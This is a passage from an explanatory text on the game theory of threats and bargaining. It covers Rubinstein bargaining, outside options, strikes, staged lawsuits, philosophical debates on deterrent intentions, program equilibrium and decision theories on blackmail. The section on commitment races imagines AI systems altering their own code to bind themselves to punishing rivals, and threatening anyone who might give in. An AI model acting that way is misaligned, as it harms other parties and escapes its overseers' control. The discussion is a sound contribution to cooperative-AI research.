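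"Present interests" are also hard to separate from reputation. A government that believes others are watching has more at stake in the current dispute, and an adversary that knows this should take its threat more seriously, even if the adversary ignores the government's record. Under Press's theory, this would be a judgement about interests. In theory, the relevance of a record should also depend on how similar the disputes are. If a state would lose 20 by fighting, giving way over an island worth 10 to it does not show whether it would fight over a province worth 50.

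The most useful evidence would come from governments that considered making a challenge and decided against it. If their records showed officials citing the other state's behaviour in similar disputes when its power and interests gave them no reason for caution, Press's theory would be hard to defend. If the officials had discussed only its forces and what it stood to lose, the correlations that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found would need another explanation. Such decisions are less well documented than crises because governments rarely keep a separate file on a challenge they never made.

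## Which threats change the terms of a bargain?

The target in the worked example can only pay 30 or refuse. In most negotiations, the target could also make a smaller offer, and the threatener could respond with another demand. When both sides can keep making offers, even a threat that everyone believes may gain the threatener very little.

### Taking turns to make offers

Economists usually study such negotiations with a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, compare it to haggling in a bazaar. Suppose Mia and Leo have 1 to divide. Mia makes an offer. If Leo refuses, he makes a counter-offer one round later, and they keep taking turns until one of them accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. Both are impatient, so a share that arrives one round later is worth only 0.9 times as much to them.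 This 0.9 is their *discount factor*.

Let x be the proposer's share in equilibrium. If Leo refuses Mia's offer, he becomes the proposer and gets x a round later, which is worth 0.9x to him now. Mia has to offer him that much and has no reason to offer more, so she keeps 1 − 0.9x. Since she is the proposer, this is also x:

x = 1 − 0.9x, so x = 1/1.9 = 0.526.

Leo gets the other 0.474 and accepts at once.

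This derivation assumes that every proposer gets the same share. Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a proof without this assumption. Let M be the most and m the least that a proposer could get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. A responder who refuses can't get more than 0.9M, so the proposer can secure at least 1 − 0.9M, and m is at least that large. A responder can also count on at least 0.9m, so M is at most 1 − 0.9m. So M − m is at most 0.9 × (M − m), which is possible only if M and m are equal.

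Ultimatums have no effect in this model. Suppose Mia demands 0.7 and says it is her final offer. Leo refuses and offers her 0.474. If she turned that down, she could expect 0.526 a round later, which is worth 0.474 now, so she gains nothing by holding out. Binmore and colleagues call a threat "bombast" if the speaker would not want to carry it out. Mia could do better if Leo thought she might be one of Abreu and Gul's inflexible bargainers, but in this model each knows exactly what the other wants.

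Patience does change the terms. If Leo's discount factor were 0.8 and Mia's were still 0.9, she would get (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.714.

The result is more extreme if each round of delay costs a fixed amount. Say it costs Mia 0.01 and Leo 0.02. Whatever split Leo expects in the next round, he would give up 0.02 to avoid waiting for it, while Mia would give up only 0.01. The split therefore keeps moving in Mia's favour until she has everything. If their costs are equal, many divisions are possible, and in some equilibria they waste time before agreeing.

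### Threatening to leave

Now suppose Leo can also leave for good after refusing an offer, in which case Mia gets nothing. His *outside option* is what he gets by leaving.

If leaving is worth 0.3 to Leo, he can threaten to leave unless Mia improves her offer of 0.474. But after refusing the offer, he could either leave for 0.3 or make a counter-offer worth 0.474 to him. He would stay, so Mia can ignore the threat and the split doesn't change.

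If the option is worth 0.6, Leo would leave rather than accept 0.474. Mia prefers 0.4 to nothing, so she offers him 0.6. She doesn't have to offer more, because if Leo refused 0.6 and made a counter-offer, he could get at most 0.64 a round later, which is worth 0.576 now. In Schelling's terms, Leo's statement that he will leave if offered less than 0.6 is a warning.

An outside option therefore either has no effect or sets a minimum on its holder's share. Economists call this the *outside-option principle*. Many had instead treated the option as the disagreement point in Nash's solution. If Leo's disagreement payoff is 0.3 and Mia's is 0, Nash's solution gives Leo a share of 0.65, the value of s that maximises (1 − s) × (s − 0.3).

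| Value of Leo's option | Leo's share if he has to choose to leave | Leo's share if the option is the disagreement point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.474 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.474 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The result also depends on when Leo can leave. Binmore and colleagues describe a variant by Shaked in which a bargainer can leave after the *other* side refuses an offer, as a dealer might hang up the telephone when a client rejects a price. The dealer can then say that an offer is final, and the client believes this in some equilibria but not in others.

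### When an option counts in full

Nash's solution gives the right answer if Leo gets the 0.3 without having to choose it. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two reasons for bargainers to reach agreement, their impatience and the risk that the talks break down. In both models, the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to agree becomes very small, provided that the disagreement point fits the reason for agreeing.

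Suppose that Mia and Leo don't mind waiting, but each refusal carries a 10 per cent chance that the talks collapse. If they do, Leo gets 0.3 and Mia gets nothing. Write a for Mia's share when she proposes and b for Leo's share when he does. Then

- a = 1 − (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9b), because Leo can refuse and take his chances;
- b = 1 − 0.9a, because Mia can do the same.

The solution gives Leo 0.63 when Mia proposes and 0.67 when he proposes. As the rounds get shorter and the risk in each gets smaller, both figures approach 0.65.

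The same equations apply if the talks never collapse, both are impatient again, and Leo earns 0.03 in every round without an agreement. That income would be worth 0.3 if the dispute never ended.

In both cases Leo gets his 0.3 without having to decide anything, so Mia has no reason to doubt that he will get it. A worker with a job offer from another firm has to resign to benefit from it, and an employer can ignore an offer worse than the worker's likely settlement. But if the worker can earn money elsewhere during the dispute, even a modest income improves the worker's settlement, because the worker loses less by waiting.

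In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the predictions of the outside-option principle against those of the conventional use of Nash's solution in the laboratory, and the outside-option principle did well by comparison.

In a later experiment, *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied the discount factor, the outside options, the chance of a breakdown and who moved first. The data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and many outcomes were inefficient. People without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicts, and people with one seemed to expect this. Behaviour still tended to differ more between conditions where the predictions differed more. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because a theory can predict better than its rival and still predict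 the actual demands badly. It is therefore safer to use the principle to judge which options matter than to predict the split.

### Striking while the talks continue

A strike hurts both sides while they keep negotiating, whereas leaving ends the negotiation. Fernandez and Glazer (1991), in *Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents*, studied a union and a firm that take turns making offers, with the union deciding each period whether to strike. They showed that the union may strike several times before they agree, even though both sides are rational and fully informed.

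In a simplified example, a company earns 100 a month before wages, and the old contract gives the workers 50 of it. They keep working for 50 a month during the talks unless the union calls a strike. The union can do this in any month without an agreement, and both sides then get nothing for that month. The union and the company take turns making one offer a month, and an agreement fixes the wage permanently. With a discount factor of 0.9, the current month counts for a tenth of each side's payoff and all later months together for nine-tenths.

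If a strike had no effect on later wages, it would leave the union with 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 50 = 45, instead of 50. The union would never strike, so the company could refuse any increase at no cost. In one equilibrium, therefore, the wage stays at 50.

In another equilibrium of the same game, both sides expect the following:

- When it is the union's turn, it asks for 76.3, and it strikes for the month if the company refuses.
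- When it is the company's turn, it offers 73.7. If it offers less, the union refuses but works that month.
- If the union ever fails to strike when it is supposed to, both sides go back to the first equilibrium, and the wage stays at 50.

Neither side gains by departing from these plans. The company keeps 23.7 if it accepts the union's demand for 76.3. It may as well accept, because refusing would earn it nothing this month and 26.3 a month after that, which is also worth 0.9 × 26.3 = 23.7. If the company refused, the union would expect 0.9 × 73.7 = 66.3 from striking and only 50 from working, so its threat to strike is credible. In a month when the company makes the offer, the union can refuse, work for 50 that month and then get 76.3 a month. That is worth 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 76.3 = 73.7, so the company has to offer that much.

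The union strikes because both sides expect a missed strike to lead to a low wage. Its gain comes from the difference between 73.7 and 50, which exists only because of that expectation. The repaired rule requires this kind of gain, one the threatener can still win by carrying out the threat.

Expectations can't make every strike threat credible. If the old wage were 85, the union could hope for at most 92.1 from the month after a strike. After a month without pay, that is worth only 82.9, so the union would rather keep its 85. With a discount factor of 0.9, no strike is credible if the old wage is above 81. The threat would also not be credible if the last month were known, as in the chain-store paradox.

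### Why informed parties might go through with a strike

Nobody strikes in either equilibrium above. But because the game has a good and a bad equilibrium for each side, the two sides can also get stuck in a costly dispute.

Suppose the union and the company both expect the union to strike for two months and then settle on a wage of 70 in the third. The union makes the first offer. If it asks for a reasonable wage straight away or fails to strike, both sides take this as a sign of weakness and expect the wage to stay at 50. If the company offers more than expected in the second month, both sides switch to the equilibrium that favours the union, and the company has to pay 73.7.

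At the start, the union expects 0.81 × 70 = 56.7 from following this plan, more than the 50 it would get by giving way. On its turn in the second month, the company expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from sitting out the rest of the strike, more than the 26.3 it would get by making an acceptable offer. So neither side can gain by ending the dispute early. Yet if they had settled for 65 at once, the union would have had 65 instead of 56.7, and the company 35 instead of 24.3.

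Economists call deliberately destroying value during talks *money burning*, as in Avery and Zemsky's *Money Burning and Multiple Equilibria in Bargaining* (1994). Haller and Holden (1990) also modelled wage bargaining between a firm and a union. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (1995) considers parties who keep dealing with each other while they negotiate, as two firms may when renewing a contract. Fernandez and Glazer suggest that tariff wars, debt negotiations and wars in general may have a similar explanation.

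All these equilibria are subgame perfect, so Selten's test does not distinguish between them. An outsider who knew every payoff would still not know whether to believe the union. The expectations are also questionable, because missing a strike does not change the union's payoffs or teach the company anything about the union's preferences, which it already knew. A strike next month would be as worthwhile as before if both sides thought so.

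Requiring *stationary* strategies, in which players do the same thing whenever they face the same choices, whatever has happened before, would exclude these equilibria. A strike could then never improve later offers, and the wage would stay at 50. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein consider this requirement hard to justify in their own bargaining model. If Mia is supposed to offer an equal split but has always demanded 60 per cent, Leo would still have to expect an equal split next time.

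The same assumption determines whether a threat is credible in a recent model of a different market, *Competition, Persuasion, and Search* (Mekonnen and Pakzad-Hurson, 2026). A buyer looks at one used car after another and can pay a broker for a report on each. The buyer would like to threaten to turn down an overpriced report. With a single broker and stationary strategies, the threat is not credible, and the broker takes the whole gain. If later offers can depend on what the buyer did earlier, and searching is cheap enough, the threat becomes credible and any division of the gain is possible.

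A union leader who wants the better equilibrium therefore has to persuade the company that a missed strike would change what both sides expect. A history of disputes in which missed strikes had this effect might help. If the company has seen the union miss strikes and still win large increases, it has no reason to expect a missed strike to lower the wage, or therefore to think that the union would strike.

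### Suing in stages

A threat that is too expensive to carry out may become credible if the threatener can pay for it in parts. *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue* (Bebchuk, 1996) applied this idea to lawsuits that would cost the plaintiff more than he can expect to win. In its main example, as retold in *Advantage Defendant* (Schwartz and Wickelgren, 2007; journal version 2009), the expected judgment is 100 and a trial would cost each side 140.

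If the parties had to pay these costs all at once, the plaintiff would lose 40 by suing. The defendant would know this and offer nothing.

Now suppose that the costs fall in two stages of 70, and that the parties can settle before each stage. Working backwards:

1. Once the plaintiff has paid for the first stage, he can spend another 70 to win 100 on average. He gains 30 by going on, so he would.
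2. Before the second stage, he will therefore accept anything above 30. The defendant faces a judgment of 100 and costs of 70, so she will pay up to 170. If they settle halfway, she pays 100.
3. In the first stage, the plaintiff can spend 70 to reach a settlement of 100. That is also worth 30 to him, so he would sue.
4. Before the first stage, the defendant expects to lose 70 in costs and 100 in the settlement. The range is again 30 to 170, and halfway is 100.

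The plaintiff can thus collect 100 for a suit that he would lose 40 by pursuing to the end.

The costs must be split fairly evenly between the two stages. If the first stage cost 110 and the second 30, the plaintiff would have to spend 110 to reach a settlement of 100, so he wouldn't start. If the first cost 30 and the second 110, he would drop the case before the second. In a companion paper, *On Divisibility and Credibility* (1996), Bebchuk argues that dividing the costs more finely may help the plaintiff and can never hurt him.

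If the parties always settle halfway, dividing a suit's costs into more stages can make the threat to pursue almost any suit credible. Suppose a case has ten stages and each costs both sides 90. The plaintiff would have to spend 900 to win 100, but before every stage he could expect that spending another 90 would bring him a settlement of 100. He could therefore still collect 100 at the outset. This result depends on the halfway split, so it matters why the defendant would agree to it.

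### What if the defendant can make a counter-offer?

Bebchuk assumes that before each stage, one side makes a single offer that the other can only accept or refuse, and that each side is equally likely to make the offer. Before the second stage, the plaintiff would demand 170 and the defendant would offer 30, for an average of 100.

Schwartz and Wickelgren object that real settlement talks don't work like this. Whatever the plaintiff demands, he has to wait for an answer, and the defendant can offer 30. He would get the same amount by going on with the case, so he has no reason to reject her offer and litigate. She could offer 31 to be safe. If he makes another demand, she can repeat her offer.

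This is an example of the outside-option principle. The plaintiff can end that round of talks by going on with the case, which is worth 30 to him. He would get nothing by continuing to bargain, because talk alone doesn't hurt the defendant, so his option of 30 sets the settlement price. Leo's option of 0.3 had no effect because he could get 0.474 by continuing to bargain.

The plaintiff would not spend 70 on the first stage to reach a settlement of 30 before the second, so the defendant does not need to offer anything at the outset. More generally, Schwartz and Wickelgren show that under these rules a settlement never exceeds what the plaintiff would gain by taking the case to judgment. Each dollar he spends raises the later settlement by one dollar, so he only recovers what he spent.

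The dispute depends on whether the settlement before the second stage would be above 70. For that, the plaintiff needs to get 40 of the 140 between 30 and 170, or a little over 28 per cent, so he doesn't need equal bargaining power.

| How the parties bargain before the second stage | Settlement | Would the plaintiff start the case? |
|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff makes one final offer | 170 | Yes |
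| A coin toss decides who makes one final offer | 100 on average | Yes |
| Both can make counter-offers, and delay doesn't hurt the defendant | 30 | No |
| Both can make counter-offers, and each round costs the defendant 2 and the plaintiff 1 | About 170 | Yes |
| The defendant makes one final offer | 30 | No |

The third and fourth rows have the same rules for making offers but opposite results. In the fourth, delay hurts the plaintiff less than the defendant, which is the same advantage Mia had over Leo. A company might be in that defendant's position if it could not sell a division or raise money while the suit was pending. To defeat the suit, the defendant must therefore be free to make counter-offers and also lose less from waiting than the plaintiff does. Schwartz and Wickelgren rely on this second condition when they observe that the defendant loses nothing if the plaintiff rejects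 her offer, as long as he does not then litigate.

A firm deadline can also help the plaintiff. If the second stage begins on a fixed date, one side makes the last offer before it, and the other can only accept or refuse. When neither side knows which of them will make that offer, the bargaining matches Bebchuk's game. His theory therefore fits cases where a deadline ends the talks or where an unresolved suit is itself a burden. The objection is stronger when the defendant doesn't mind leaving the suit pending for months.

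The same question arises for the plaintiff in Rasmusen's game who pays his lawyer in advance. Once he has paid the 140, he will settle for anything above 100, while the defendant will pay up to 240. Rasmusen lets the plaintiff make one final offer, so the plaintiff gets 240 and makes a profit of 100. If the defendant can instead answer every demand with 100, the plaintiff loses 40 and should not have paid the lawyer. Rasmusen also notes that the defendant could pay her own legal costs first. Companies that employ salaried lawyers have less to save by settling, and he suggests that this may be one reason to employ them.

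### Defendants can use the same method

Schwartz and Wickelgren argue that paying legal costs in stages works better for defendants. Suppose a claim is worth 200, and the defendant could raise a defence that would reduce it to 100 but cost each side 140. If she had to pay all at once, she would spend 140 to save 100, so the plaintiff would not believe she would raise the defence and would hold out for 200.

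The defence becomes credible when there are two stages, each costing 70 per side. After the first stage, the defendant can save 100 by spending another 70. The plaintiff can then expect a judgment of 100 at a further cost of 70, so he would settle for 30. The defendant can therefore spend 70 in the first stage to reduce what she pays him from 200 to 30. Since the plaintiff would also have to spend 70 in the first stage to get that 30, he drops his claim, which was worth 200. If the claim had been worth 300, he would have settled for 60.

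The defendant succeeds where the plaintiff failed because her spending also makes continuing the case less attractive to him. The plaintiff's spending has no comparable effect on the defendant, who can end the case by paying him what he would get from continuing it. But this comparison, too, assumes that delay doesn't hurt her.

### Other reasons to believe an unprofitable suit

*Negative Expected-Value Suits* (Bebchuk and Klement, 2009) lists several ways an unprofitable suit can produce a settlement even if the plaintiff does not divide his costs. One is private information, which lets a weak plaintiff pass for a strong one, as in the bluffing equilibrium described earlier.

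A threat to sue can also get the plaintiff a settlement when nobody believes he would go to trial, because the defendant may have to spend money before he does. Say she has to pay a lawyer 20 to answer the complaint or lose by default. She would pay the plaintiff up to 20 to avoid that expense, even if she were sure that he would drop the case as soon as she answered.

The parties may also learn something during the case. *The Unexpected Value of Litigation* (Grundfest and Huang, 2006) examines this possibility. Suppose the first stage costs the plaintiff 40 and reveals whether his claim is worth 200 or nothing, which are equally likely. The second stage costs another 100. If he had to go through both stages whatever he learned, he would expect to win 100 and spend 140. But he can drop the case if the claim turns out to be worthless. Half the time he will go on and gain 100 after paying for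 the second stage, so the first stage is worth 50 to him, 10 more than it costs. His threat to start the case is therefore credible even if the defendant can answer every demand with the lowest offer the plaintiff would accept, though that offer is only 10.

### Haggling over the worked example

Counter-offers make a large difference to the threats discussed earlier. Suppose the target in the worked example can answer the demand for 30 with any amount, knows the threatener's type, and loses nothing by waiting. A reluctant threatener would lose 20 by carrying out the threat. Like Leo's option of 0.3, carrying it out is worse than staying in the talks, so the target pays nothing.

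A willing threatener would gain 5 by carrying out its threat. When the target could only pay 30 or refuse, it paid. Now it can also offer 6, which is more than the threatener would gain by punishing it. The threatener therefore collects only 6, even though the threat is fully credible and would harm the target by 100. To get the full 30, the threatener must prevent the target from making a smaller offer. A bank robber, for example, has good reason to give the teller no time to haggle.

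## Can it be rational to carry out a failed threat, or to ignore a believable one?

Suppose the target in the worked example can see what kind of agent it faces. A threatener that always punishes a refusal collects 30, because the target would rather lose 30 than 100. One that does whatever is best for it at the time collects nothing, because the target knows it would back down. A threatener therefore does better if it is the kind of agent that carries out its threats, even though it never gains by carrying one out. Contracts and delegates can bind a threatener from outside, but philosophers have asked whether a rational agent needs them, or whether it could resolve to punish and then do it.

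Targets have a similar problem. A target that everyone expects to refuse might never receive a threat. But if it does, and the threatener is certain to carry it out, refusing leaves the target 70 worse off than giving in.

### Intending to do what one has no reason to do

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, posed the problem as a moral one. A nation can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate, and a bluff would probably leak, so it must really intend to retaliate. But if the attack came, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because doing so would kill many millions of innocent people.

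Kavka concludes that it can be right to intend something that would be wrong to do. Aquinas, Kant and Bentham, among others, seem to have assumed the opposite. An intention usually matters only because it leads to an act. But an intention to retaliate also affects what the enemy does, and if it deters an attack, the retaliation never happens.

Kavka also argues that a rational and morally good agent could not form this intention. It could pledge to retaliate, but a rational intention has to rest on reasons to carry it out, and all the reasons here are for *having* the intention. To form it, the agent would first have to corrupt itself, and Kavka thinks this could be the right thing to do.

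The worked example has the same structure, with self-interest in place of morality. The threatener has a reason to intend to punish, which is the prospect of 30, but no reason to actually punish. If it can intend only what it has reason to do, it can't form the intention, and a target that can read its intentions will refuse.

Kavka expected such situations to be rare, because bluffing usually works about as well as a real intention. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, added that the intention may be wrong for ordinary reasons, such as being too risky or unlikely to succeed. In the remaining cases, Lewis accepted the paradox that it is right to form the intention and wrong to act on it.

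### Gauthier's two answers

The philosopher David Gauthier at first rejected this split. In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), he argued that if it is rational to form a deterrent intention, it is also rational to act on it when deterrence fails. In his view, the agent already counted the loss from punishing, weighted by the chance of a refusal, when it chose its policy, and should not count it again.

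As in the earlier example of tied hands, a threatener that punishes every refusal gains 25 on average if nine targets in ten give in, so it should adopt that policy. On Gauthier's view, it should then punish the tenth target, who refuses, even though it loses 20 by doing so.

MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, denies that carrying out a threat is rational just because intending to do so was useful. He defends retaliation by arguing that an agent may rationally change its preferences if having the new ones would better satisfy the old ones. A reluctant threatener that taught itself to enjoy punishing refusals would want to retaliate, and its threat would become a warning. This solution requires an ability to choose what one wants, which people have only to a small degree.

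Gauthier later changed his mind about threats. In *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994), the test is whether carrying out a plan leaves the agent better off than if it had never adopted the plan. A blackmailer who takes 30 and promises to burn the photographs might lose 10 by burning them, because he could have sold them. He still ends up with 20, more than the 0 he would have had without the deal, so he should keep his promise. A threatener that punishes a refusal ends up with −20, less than the 0 it would have had if it had never made the threat, so it should back down.

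Under the revised theory, a target can trust a rational blackmailer's assurance but has no reason to fear his threat. But MacIntosh explains in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* that Gauthier held the correct theory of rationality to be the one that would serve agents best if they obeyed it. When nine visible targets in ten give in, a threatener that obeys the 1984 theory expects 25, and one that obeys the 1994 theory gets nothing. By that standard, the earlier theory seems to do better here, though MacIntosh finds problems with both.

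### Parfit's coconut

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit replied to the earlier argument with a story about two men on a desert island. One has a bomb that could destroy the island and has made himself someone who always carries out his threats. He uses threats to make the other man work for him. The second man then makes himself someone who always ignores threats, and lets the first man see it. This is sensible, because threatening him is now pointless.

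One day the man with the bomb forgets about the change. He demands a coconut and threatens to blow up the island if he doesn't get it. The other man knows the threat is real but refuses, and both die.

Parfit thinks it was rational to become a man who ignores threats, but irrational to die for a coconut. A disposition can be worth having even though it sometimes leads to irrational acts. The same is true of the man with the bomb, who gained from his disposition for years and then killed himself by acting on it.

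In the worked example, Parfit and the early Gauthier agree that the threatener should adopt the policy that gains 25 on average. They disagree about the tenth case, which Gauthier judges as part of the policy and Parfit judges by its own payoff of −20. If Gauthier was right, a target should expect a perfectly rational threatener that has adopted the policy to punish a refusal. If Parfit was right, the target has to work out whether the threatener has managed to make itself irrational, and the threatener's general good sense is not evidence that it has.

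### Anger as a commitment

People may already have a disposition of this kind. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions commit people to act against their material interests. In one of his examples, Smith considers stealing a briefcase worth $200 from Jones. Jones would lose $300 in earnings by going to court to get it back, so if he cares only about money, he will let Smith keep it. But if Smith knows that Jones would be furious and take him to court anyway, he will leave the briefcase alone. Jones's temper then protects his briefcase, and he loses the $300 only if Smith steals it despite the threat.

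For this to work, Smith must be able to recognise Jones's temper, and calm people must find it hard to imitate. Frank pointed to signs such as facial expressions, which people control poorly. If anyone could fake them, Smith would learn no more from an angry face than from a threat that takes no effort to make.

Anger could also make a reluctant threatener willing to punish, but it can commit a target to refusing too. Anger usually comes from feeling wronged, and the target of extortion has more cause to feel that than the extortioner does. Suppose that giving in would also humiliate the target in the worked example, adding 40 to its loss. Its loss from complying then rises from 30 to 70, so the critical risk rises from 0.3 to 0.7. A threatener that can see this has less reason to make the threat.

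### Programs that read each other

Software agents might not need to look angry to make a threat believable, because they could show each other their code. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this possibility in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In his model, each player submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the other before acting.

His main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player hands in a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Both programs then cooperate. If one player handed in a different program, the other's program would defect, so neither has a reason to change. Such a pair of programs is a *program equilibrium*. Comparing texts is fragile because one extra comma would make the programs defect. Later researchers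 have therefore looked for programs that respond to what the other program would do instead of how its code is written.

In the worked example, the threatener could submit a firm program, which threatens everyone and punishes every refusal, or a selective one, which threatens only targets whose code shows they would pay. The target's program could give in to threateners that would punish it, or always refuse. The table lists the target's payoff first.

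| | Firm threatener | Selective threatener |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | −30, +30 | −30, +30 |
| Target always refuses | −100, −20 | 0, 0 |

If the threatener is firm, the target does best by giving in, and if the target always refuses, the threatener does best by being selective. Both combinations are equilibria. Selten's test cannot rule out the equilibrium with a firm threatener here, because a program that has already been handed in cannot be changed after a refusal.

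Readable code can therefore make a threat credible even when carrying it out would hurt the threatener, and it can also make a refusal to give in credible. Whether the threat or the refusal succeeds depends on which side adapts to the other.

### Why threaten an agent that never pays?

Two theories of rational choice recommend that the target not adapt. They differ from *causal decision theory*, the standard view, under which an agent considers only the future effects of its act. Under that view, a target that has received a threat and thinks p is above 0.3 should pay.

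Under *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent should instead follow the policy that would have looked best before it learned what situation it was in. Under *functional decision theory*, from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017), it should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure has an effect, including in the mind of anyone who predicts its choice. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a blackmailer who can start a program that, unless the victim pays, will publish a secret damaging to both sides. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Under functional decision theory, the victim should refuse, since a victim who would refuse doesn't get blackmailed.

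This argument doesn't require perfect prediction. Suppose the threatener in the worked example predicts the target's policy correctly with probability a, makes a threat only if it predicts payment, and cannot back down afterwards. A target that always pays receives a threat with probability a and loses 30a on average. A target that always refuses receives a threat only when the threatener predicts wrongly, and loses 100(1 − a) on average.

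| Accuracy of the prediction | Average payoff of a target that always pays | Average payoff of a target that always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −30 | 0 |
| 90% | −27 | −10 |
| 77% | −23 | −23 |
| 60% | −18 | −40 |

Refusing is the better policy if the threatener correctly predicts whether the target would give in more than about 77 per cent of the time. But even at 90 per cent, one refuser in ten receives a threat and loses 100, when it could have given in and lost 30. These refusers are in the same position as Parfit's islander. Defenders of the policy reply that a target willing to give in at that point would have received far more threats. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that this threat has already arrived.

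### Where a policy of refusal fails

Many threateners can't predict what an individual target will do and know only what share of targets would pay. If half would pay, a threat is worth an average of 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 5, so the threatener threatens everyone, and those who refuse lose 100 each. The threats stop only when fewer than 40 per cent of targets would pay. Refusers help protect other people, including those who would have paid, by lowering this share, but one more refuser barely changes it. This is why a law against paying ransoms tries to change everyone's policy at once.

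Refusal also fails against threateners that gain by carrying out their threats. A willing threatener gets 5 by punishing, so it will threaten even a target it knows will refuse. Suppose that one threatener in ten is willing and that the others predict the target perfectly. A target that always refuses loses 100 in a tenth of its encounters, or 10 on average, while a target that always pays loses 30 every time. Always paying is better if the share of willing threateners is above three in ten, which is again the critical risk.

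A more careful target would pay willing threateners and refuse reluctant ones, and so lose only 3 on average. But reluctant threateners would then try to look willing or, as MacIntosh suggests, become willing. To deter them, the target would have to refuse threateners that had acquired a taste for punishing in order to extort money, but pay those that had always had it. It would therefore need to know a threatener's history as well as its current goals.

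The policy can fail even against a reluctant threatener if the threatener ignores it. The firm program in the table above threatens everyone, regardless of their code, so a target that always refuses gains nothing from being predictable.

### The race to commit first

If each side does best when the other adapts, each has a reason to fix its own policy early. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers this incentive among agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation is at stake. Between two such agents, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

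An agent commits "first" if the other agent learns of its commitment before making its own, regardless of which commitment is made earlier in time. An agent that can predict another's commitment may give in to it before the other has made it.

The danger is that agents will commit before they have thought enough. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying differently. One defines it as demanding more than Nash's bargaining solution would give. The other uses a rival solution by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, which divides the gains in proportion to the most each side could hope for.

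Suppose A and B have to share 100 hours on a computer, and A can use at most 60 hours while B can use all 100. Nash's solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the time in the ratio 60 to 100, which gives A 37.5 hours and B 62.5. If A has committed to Nash's solution and B to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, their demands add up to 112.5 hours, and each regards the other as a bully.

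DiGiovanni (2026) points out in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that an agent may reject a commitment that lapses when it conflicts with another commitment, even though it might seem safer, because the other side would exploit it by demanding more.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that intelligent agents would see the disaster coming. He answers that they would gain collectively by waiting and learning more, but each would gain individually by committing sooner. He also considers the objection that people rarely get into such fights, and replies that an AI system could bind itself by altering its code, while people can seldom make lifelong commitments at will. He held these claims weakly and was not sure the problem is a big one. The race to commit first depends on the loser giving in. If agents ignored every commitment made to exploit them, committing early would gain nothing,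 but they would first need a way to recognise exploitation.

### What counts as a threat?

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Suppose one driver always goes straight. The other says that she will go straight too unless they take turns swerving. He has a policy of ignoring threats, and he regards this as one because a crash would hurt her as well. She can call his going straight a threat for the same reason, and if both drivers ignore threats, they crash.

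To call one side the threatener, we need a neutral *baseline*, which is what would happen if nobody were trying to influence anybody. The worked example assumes one, since both sides get 0 if the threatener never turns up. Choosing a baseline is harder in a continuing relationship. Suppose a farmer has always let his neighbour cross his field, but now says he will lock the gate unless the neighbour pays him 10 a year. This is a threat compared with last year, but if the baseline is what the farmer would do if the neighbour could never pay, it is a threat only if he has no other reason to lock the gate.

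Nash's theory assumes that threats are binding, so the question doesn't arise, but the theory rewards the ability to do harm. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows that bargaining from such threats can leave a party worse off than in an equilibrium without any agreement. He suggests that 2022 work by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor may help.

Diffractor proposes the *ROSE value*, a way to divide gains that does not reward players for acquiring new means of harming each other. Its simplest version is for games where one player can act and the other can only pay. The player who can act gets what its favourite action would be worth to it if it ignored the other player. The player who can only pay gets the rest of the largest total the two could achieve. If both can act, the ROSE value averages the results of two versions of the game, with a different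 player moving first in each.

The table applies the simple version to the worked example, assuming that the target can pay any amount.

| What execution does | Payment with Nash's binding threats | Payment under the ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Costs the target 100 and the threatener 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Costs the target 1,000 and the threatener 20 | 490 | 0 |
| Costs the target 100 and gains the threatener 5 | 52.5 | 5 |

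A reluctant threatener gets nothing, however much harm it could do, because it prefers doing nothing to any other action. A willing threatener gets 5, the amount it would have gained by punishing.

However, ignoring everything people do only to get paid can also rule out ordinary trade. Suppose a baker has spent $1 on a loaf that he will throw away if nobody buys it. He gains nothing by throwing it away, so the ROSE value gives him no more than a token cent for it. To cover his costs, he has to strike a deal before he bakes. The result depends on when the bargaining starts, which a threatener can also exploit. If it could make itself enjoy punishing others enough to gain 30 from it, it would be entitled to 30. Diffractor acknowledged that the value resists only certain kinds of threat.

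### Giving threats a harmless object

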